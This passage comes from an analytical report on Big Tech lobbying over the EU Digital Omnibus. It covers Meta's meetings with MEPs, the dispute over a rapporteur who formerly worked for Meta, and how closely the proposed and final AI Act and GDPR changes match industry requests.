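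Besides Meta's strategy, the size of the groups and the disclosure rules also changed between the terms. The three groups have about 180 seats, a third more than the 135 that the comparable groups, the ECR and Identity and Democracy, had at the start of the 2019 term. Disclosure grew far more, because all MEPs must now publish their meetings, not just committee chairs and rapporteurs. Porche found that MEPs published about four times as many meetings in the first year of this term as in a similar period of the last.

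One meeting in five years is equivalent to 0.3 in 18 months. Adjusting for a fourfold rise in disclosure and a third more seats brings that to fewer than two meetings, far short of 38. But the fourfold rise is an average for all MEPs. Other groups had kept Identity and Democracy out of most rapporteur posts, so few of its members had to publish their meetings, and Meta may have met them many times without leaving a record. A real increase is likely, but nobody can measure it nearly as precisely as "38 against one" suggests.

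Comparisons within the current term avoid this problem. The three groups hold 27% of seats but received 11.8% of the meetings that all American organisations had with MEPs, according to Dalla Vecchia and Di Sario. Meta's estimated share is higher. If it had kept up its pace of 63 meetings per half-year, it would have met MEPs about 190 times by January 2026, and its 38 meetings with the three groups would make up about 20% of the total, still less than their share of seats. Vranken told Dalla Vecchia and Di Sario that Meta's attention to the groups increased later, and that from December 2025 to January 2026 it met the Patriots more than any other group. The real number of meetings could be higher than the published one, because the Patriots account for only 4% of all published meetings despite being Parliament's third-largest group.

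Vranken thinks Meta is counting on the EPP to pass deregulation with votes from the far right, as the EPP did with an earlier omnibus on corporate sustainability rules. Meta did not respond to The Brussels Times. CCIA Europe, a trade association for large tech companies, denied that its own meetings with far-right MEPs had increased and would not comment on its members' contacts.

### The rapporteur who had worked for Meta

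In February 2026 Salla became the industry committee's rapporteur for the data half of the Digital Omnibus. She had been Meta's head of EU affairs from May 2020 to April 2023. Seven watchdog organisations, including Corporate Europe Observatory, LobbyControl and Transparency International EU, asked the committee to withdraw the appointment. In their letter, published in *Call to withdraw European Parliament's Digital Omnibus rapporteur appointment* (Engelbrecht-Bogdanov, 2026), they note that Salla had lobbied for Meta on EU privacy rules and that many of her former team still lobby MEPs. The letter also lists two meetings between Salla and Meta, in September 2024 and January 2025.

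The watchdogs' main procedural complaint is that Salla should have named her work for Meta as a potential conflict of interest and did not. A rapporteur must state whether she is aware of a conflict. In *Declaration on awareness of conflicts of interest*, Salla (2026) confirmed her commitment to Parliament's conduct rules on 12 February. According to Vranken, naming the Meta work would have triggered a committee vote on Salla's appointment, which she might well have won.

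Salla denied any wrongdoing. In an email to Dalla Vecchia and Di Sario, she wrote that "everything has been done transparently" and in line with Parliament's rules. She said that her meetings with companies are public, that she sold all her Meta shares when she was elected to the Finnish parliament in 2023, and that she has had no ties to the company since. She told The Brussels Times (*Ex-Meta lobbyist put in charge of EU's digital rules*) that she wanted clear rules that support competitiveness while still protecting people's rights.

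Committee members disagreed about the appointment. Sara Matthieu, a Belgian Green, called it "unacceptable". Yvan Verougstraete, a Belgian liberal and a vice-chair of the committee, said it raised "legitimate questions" and required extra vigilance, but that inside knowledge of the platforms could be "an asset". He also noted that other MEPs would debate and amend the text.

The meeting records add little to either side's case. Salla had 23 meetings with 21 American companies in 16 months, which ranks her 13th among MEPs by Dalla Vecchia and Di Sario's count. Her two listed meetings with Meta were at least ten months before the Commission published the proposal and more than a year before she became rapporteur, so they are not evidence that Meta lobbied her in that role. The dispute is mainly about whether a lobbying job that ended almost three years earlier still counts as a conflict of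 interest.

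## Lobbying papers and the proposed law: evidence of influence and the replies

The declared sums cannot show what anyone spent on the Digital Omnibus, because registrants do not break them down by individual law and most of the sums in the October 2025 study cover a year that ended before the proposal. Meeting records rarely show what a company asked for or whether it got it.

In January 2026 Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl tried to close this gap by comparing eight of the Commission's proposed changes with passages from industry papers. Five concern the GDPR and the cookie rules: the definition of personal data, people's right to see their own data, AI training, automated decisions, and cookies. Three concern the AI Act: the delay of the high-risk duties, the registration of AI systems, and the use of sensitive data to detect bias. Most of the papers were replies to the Commission's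 call for evidence, which ran from 16 September to 14 October 2025. The groups also used papers from Germany's lobby register and a letter to the Danish government, which then held the Council presidency. The wording on both sides is public, so anyone can check the comparison.

### The delay of the high-risk duties

The groups quote three organisations that wanted a delay. Their requests differed from each other and from what the Commission proposed.

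| | What would wait | Until when |
|---|---|---|
| CCIA | The AI Act | "at least 12 months after relevant guidance, codes of practice, or technical standards" appear |
| DigitalEurope | High-risk duties | "at least 12 months after relevant harmonised standards are published" |
| Meta | The AI Act | No date; a pause to allow "meaningful reforms" |
| Commission's proposal | High-risk duties | Six months (stand-alone systems) or 12 months (AI in products) after the Commission confirms that enough support is available, and by December 2027 or August 2028 at the latest |
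| Final law | High-risk duties | December 2027 or August 2028 |

The Commission accepted tying the start date to standards. Both associations wanted a 12-month period, but the Commission proposed 12 months only for AI in products and six months for stand-alone systems. It also set final deadlines, which neither association had requested in the passages quoted. Meta got much less than it asked for, because the rules for general-purpose AI models, in force since August 2025, continued to apply.

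*AI omnibus* (2026), DigitalEurope's position paper from February, objected that companies need at least 12 months to build new standards into their products. It asked Parliament and the Council to make December 2027 and August 2028 the default dates, and they did. The final law is closer to DigitalEurope's request than the Commission's proposal was, although the dates were the Commission's own. The law still doesn't guarantee 12 months. Providers of stand-alone systems will have less than that for any standard that appears after 2 December 2026, and DigitalEurope expected several to arrive in late 2026 or 2027.

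The delay is weak evidence of influence because there were practical reasons for it. DigitalEurope cites a November 2025 report to the European standards bodies' AI committee for its estimate that only a limited number of standards would be ready by mid-2026. Few countries had met the August 2025 deadline for naming their enforcement authorities. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) gives the same two reasons for the delay. The Commission would have had to respond to the missing standards even without lobbying, but it could have kept the original date and issued interim guidance. The late standards therefore do not fully explain why it chose a delay of up to 16 months.

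### The registration of exempt systems

The AI Act lets providers decide for themselves that a system used in a high-risk area, such as hiring, is exempt because it performs only a narrow or preparatory task. They must still register the system in a public EU database, a duty the Commission proposed to delete.

Dot Europe, a Brussels association of internet companies whose members include Big Tech firms, had asked for almost exactly that. It wrote that a provider with "concrete justifications" for an exemption "should not be required to register its system in the high-risk AI database". DigitalEurope wanted to abolish both the registration of AI systems and the databases. The Commission kept registration for systems that count as high-risk, so its proposal was much closer to Dot Europe's request than to DigitalEurope's.

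Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl write that the change would have removed "any possibility of public oversight". The public would have lost its view of these systems, but regulators would have kept some access. The law firm Stephenson Harwood notes in *The "Digital Omnibus"* that providers would still have had to document their reasoning and hand it over on request. To make that request, a regulator would first have had to learn that the system existed.

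Late standards do not explain this change, since a provider can register an exempt system without them, and the savings explain little. *The EU's Digital Omnibus is heading in the wrong direction* (2026), an analysis by the Berlin think tank Jacques Delors Centre, reports that the Commission expected the change to save companies €100 each, or €148,500 a year in total. That is at most 0.05% of the €297 million to €433 million in savings it expected from the whole AI half. The registration change is therefore better evidence of influence than the delay, although the Commission might have chosen it without lobbying if it was looking for any duty it could cut.

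The industry lost this gain when Parliament and the Council kept the duty and only reduced the information that providers must enter. *AI Omnibus*, published by the digital rights network EDRi, describes a joint letter in which sixty organisations, public authorities and individuals had urged lawmakers to reject the deletion.

### Automated decisions and the insurers

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that a computer makes without human involvement and that seriously affect someone, such as refusing a loan. One exception covers decisions necessary for a contract. The Commission proposed adding that this exception applies even if a person could have made the decision.

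Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl credit this change mainly to insurers, though they expect Big Tech to benefit too, for instance by automating more content moderation. Insurance Europe, the insurers' federation, had asked the Commission to treat Article 22 as a right that people can invoke rather than a ban that applies in advance. The Commission did not do so, and its text still allows solely automated decisions only under listed conditions, so it matches the insurers' request only loosely. The link to Big Tech is weaker still, because in the passage the groups quote, CCIA complains only that definitions in three EU laws overlap.

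Insurance Europe (2026) replied that the proposal leaves every safeguard in place, including the right to contest a decision and to have a person step in. DigitalEurope's *Digital omnibus* (2026), its paper on the data half, also argues that the substance of Article 22 would stay the same. Both are right that the safeguards would remain, but neither deals with the added clause, which would make the contract exception easier to use.

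Insurance Europe also disputed the groups' account of a 2023 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice. The court held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the result, so Article 22 and its exceptions apply to the credit agency as well. The groups overstate the ruling when they write that banks and insurers may not use credit scores based on profiling to decide on loans.

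### From likeness to influence

The Good Lobby (2026) counts seven of the eight changes as close matches with Big Tech's positions and writes that it looks "very much like the tech industry did the drafting". Similar positions cannot establish that the industry drafted the changes, and some of the seven matches are not very close.

In August 2025 Google asked the German government to support letting companies refuse people's requests for access to their personal data if answering would take disproportionate effort. The Commission instead proposed letting companies refuse requests that people make for purposes other than protecting their data. Both changes would weaken the right of access, but on different grounds.

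Google's first choice was to move the cookie rules entirely into the GDPR. The Commission moved only part of them, but included an exemption for measuring a website's audience, which Google had named as a fallback. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl count this as a success for the industry. DigitalEurope calls the partial move "by far the most problematic part" of the package.

Two other proposals match the lobbying papers much more closely. CCIA and DigitalEurope both wanted the GDPR to confirm "legitimate interest" as a basis for AI training, and the Commission included this in its proposal. Google and the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), an American trade association, wanted providers of all AI systems, not just high-risk ones, to be allowed to use sensitive data to detect bias, and the Commission proposed that too.

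The groups do not explain how they chose the eight changes. The call for evidence alone drew 513 responses, so almost any change the Commission proposed would have matched some company's request. A better test would be to list all the demands from industry and its opponents and count how many the Commission accepted.

DigitalEurope's papers supply part of such a list. Before the proposal, the association had made only two recommendations on the GDPR, about legitimate interest and the definition of personal data, and it writes that the Commission "broadly takes up" both. It did worse on other laws. It wanted data sharing under the Data Act to become voluntary, but the Commission kept it mandatory. It wanted software services fully exempt from the rules that help customers switch cloud providers, but got only a narrow exemption for older contracts. The Commission also left unchanged the main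 obligations of the Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security rules for digital products.

Some of the proposals went against DigitalEurope's wishes. Public bodies could charge very large companies more for reusing public data, and people would have an unconditional right to object to the use of their data for AI training. DigitalEurope was still lobbying for amendments when it published this assessment, so it had a reason to play down its gains. But readers can check its failed demands against the proposal as easily as its successful ones.

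The AI Act shows what happened to industry demands after the Commission had made its proposal.

| Industry request | Commission's proposal | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| End all registration of AI systems (DigitalEurope) | End it for systems that providers consider exempt | Keep it, with less information required |
| Regulate AI in machinery, radio equipment and other products through each product's own law (DigitalEurope) | Not included | Granted for machinery |
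| Allow 12 more months for labelling AI-generated content, for providers and users of existing systems (DigitalEurope) | Six months, for providers only | Four months, for providers only |
| Allow sensitive data for detecting bias in all AI systems (Google, ITI) | Granted | Granted, under a stricter test |
| Pass the delay as a separate, faster law (DigitalEurope) | Not included | Not granted |

Parliament and the Council gave machinery makers a concession that the Commission had not proposed, but cut back the tech industry's gains on registration and labelling. The January analysis predates these changes. DigitalEurope could still lose one of its two GDPR gains in the data half of the Omnibus, because national governments want to keep the current definition of personal data.

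People who agree with the industry that the AI Act is too strict can also be disappointed by the result. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, a commentary on the final AI law, Raposo (2026) calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU mainly gave itself more time.

### Other explanations

Political support for lighter regulation had been growing since 2024, when Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, gave the Commission a report on Europe's weak competitiveness. *Rethinking the Digital Omnibus* (2026), by the French think tank Renaissance Numérique, calls that report "the turning point". The Jacques Delors Centre also points to leaders in the EPP, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen's party, who thought regulation had gone too far in her first term. The Commission now aims to cut administrative burdens by 25% for all businesses, and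 by 35% for small and medium-sized ones, by 2030. This background explains why the Commission wanted to simplify digital law, but not why it chose particular articles.

A recent Court of Justice judgment on pseudonymised data, in which codes or aliases replace people's names, partly explains the proposed change to the definition of personal data. The Commission wanted the definition to reflect the judgment, but the EU's data protection authorities objected that the proposal went well beyond it.

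National governments, like the industry, wanted less strict digital rules. The German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, and the French president, Emmanuel Macron, called for them at a summit in Berlin on 18 November 2025, according to European Newsroom. They spoke a day before the proposal, too late to shape it, but the Commission had already asked governments for their views in June and September.

The Jacques Delors Centre reports that the German government pushed for the limit on access requests to stop people from abusing them. But Google had lobbied that government on the same article three months before the proposal, so companies may have influenced the Commission partly through Germany.

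The effect of US pressure is equally hard to separate from that of lobbying. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl write that the Trump administration backed the industry's campaign to delay the AI Act. The US government has its own means of pressure, such as tariffs, and might have got concessions even if the companies had not lobbied. The groups' comparison of texts cannot show how much each contributed.

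The Commission did not carry out an impact assessment for the AI half of the Omnibus, saying that the amendments were technical and left no real options to compare. Such an assessment, in which the Commission compares policy options and explains its choice, would have made its reasons easier to judge. The Jacques Delors Centre disagrees with the Commission and notes that it could at least have examined how delaying the high-risk rules would affect the people they protect.

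### How the industry and the Commission replied

The Business and Human Rights Centre, which asks companies to respond to allegations about human rights, invited eight organisations to comment on the January analysis. Only DigitalEurope and Insurance Europe gave substantive replies. Google, Meta and Microsoft did not reply. The centre's notices show that CCIA declined to comment and list no response from Dot Europe or ITI.

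The centre's page also carries replies to Corporate Europe Observatory's February 2026 report on lobbying against the planned Digital Fairness Act. Apple, Snap, TikTok and several associations rejected the report's claims. The centre had not asked them about the Digital Omnibus, so their replies do not cover the January analysis. DigitalEurope sent a single reply to both reports, with a separate passage on the Digital Fairness Act.

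DigitalEurope (2026) objected above all to the suggestion that it represents only or mainly Big Tech. Its members are 43 national associations and 120 companies, from industries including healthcare, energy and manufacturing. Each member has one vote, and all companies pay the same fee. On these figures, the five Big Tech companies would have 5 of 163 votes. Votes don't fully measure influence, because large companies can assign more staff to working groups and may also belong to the national associations. DigitalEurope did not deny making the requests the groups quoted, but said its GDPR proposals would clarify existing concepts without removing core safeguards.

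The objection matters more for some of the eight changes than for others. Meta and CCIA themselves called for a delay of the AI Act, so Big Tech clearly wanted it, as did other industries. On registration, the groups quote only DigitalEurope and Dot Europe. Big Tech companies belong to both associations, but the quotations do not show that they were behind the request.

The Commission rejects the groups' claim. A spokesperson quoted in Inside Telecom's *EU Tech Rules Face US Pressure* (2026) called the package the result of a "comprehensive, transparent process". Three consultations in spring 2025 drew 718 responses, 106 small and medium-sized companies answered a separate survey, and the call for evidence received 513 replies, so The Good Lobby is wrong to suggest that the Commission skipped public consultation. But the number of responses does not show whose advice the Commission followed.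 In its explanation of the AI proposal, the Commission also mentions "a large number of bilateral meetings" with stakeholders, without giving the number or naming the participants.
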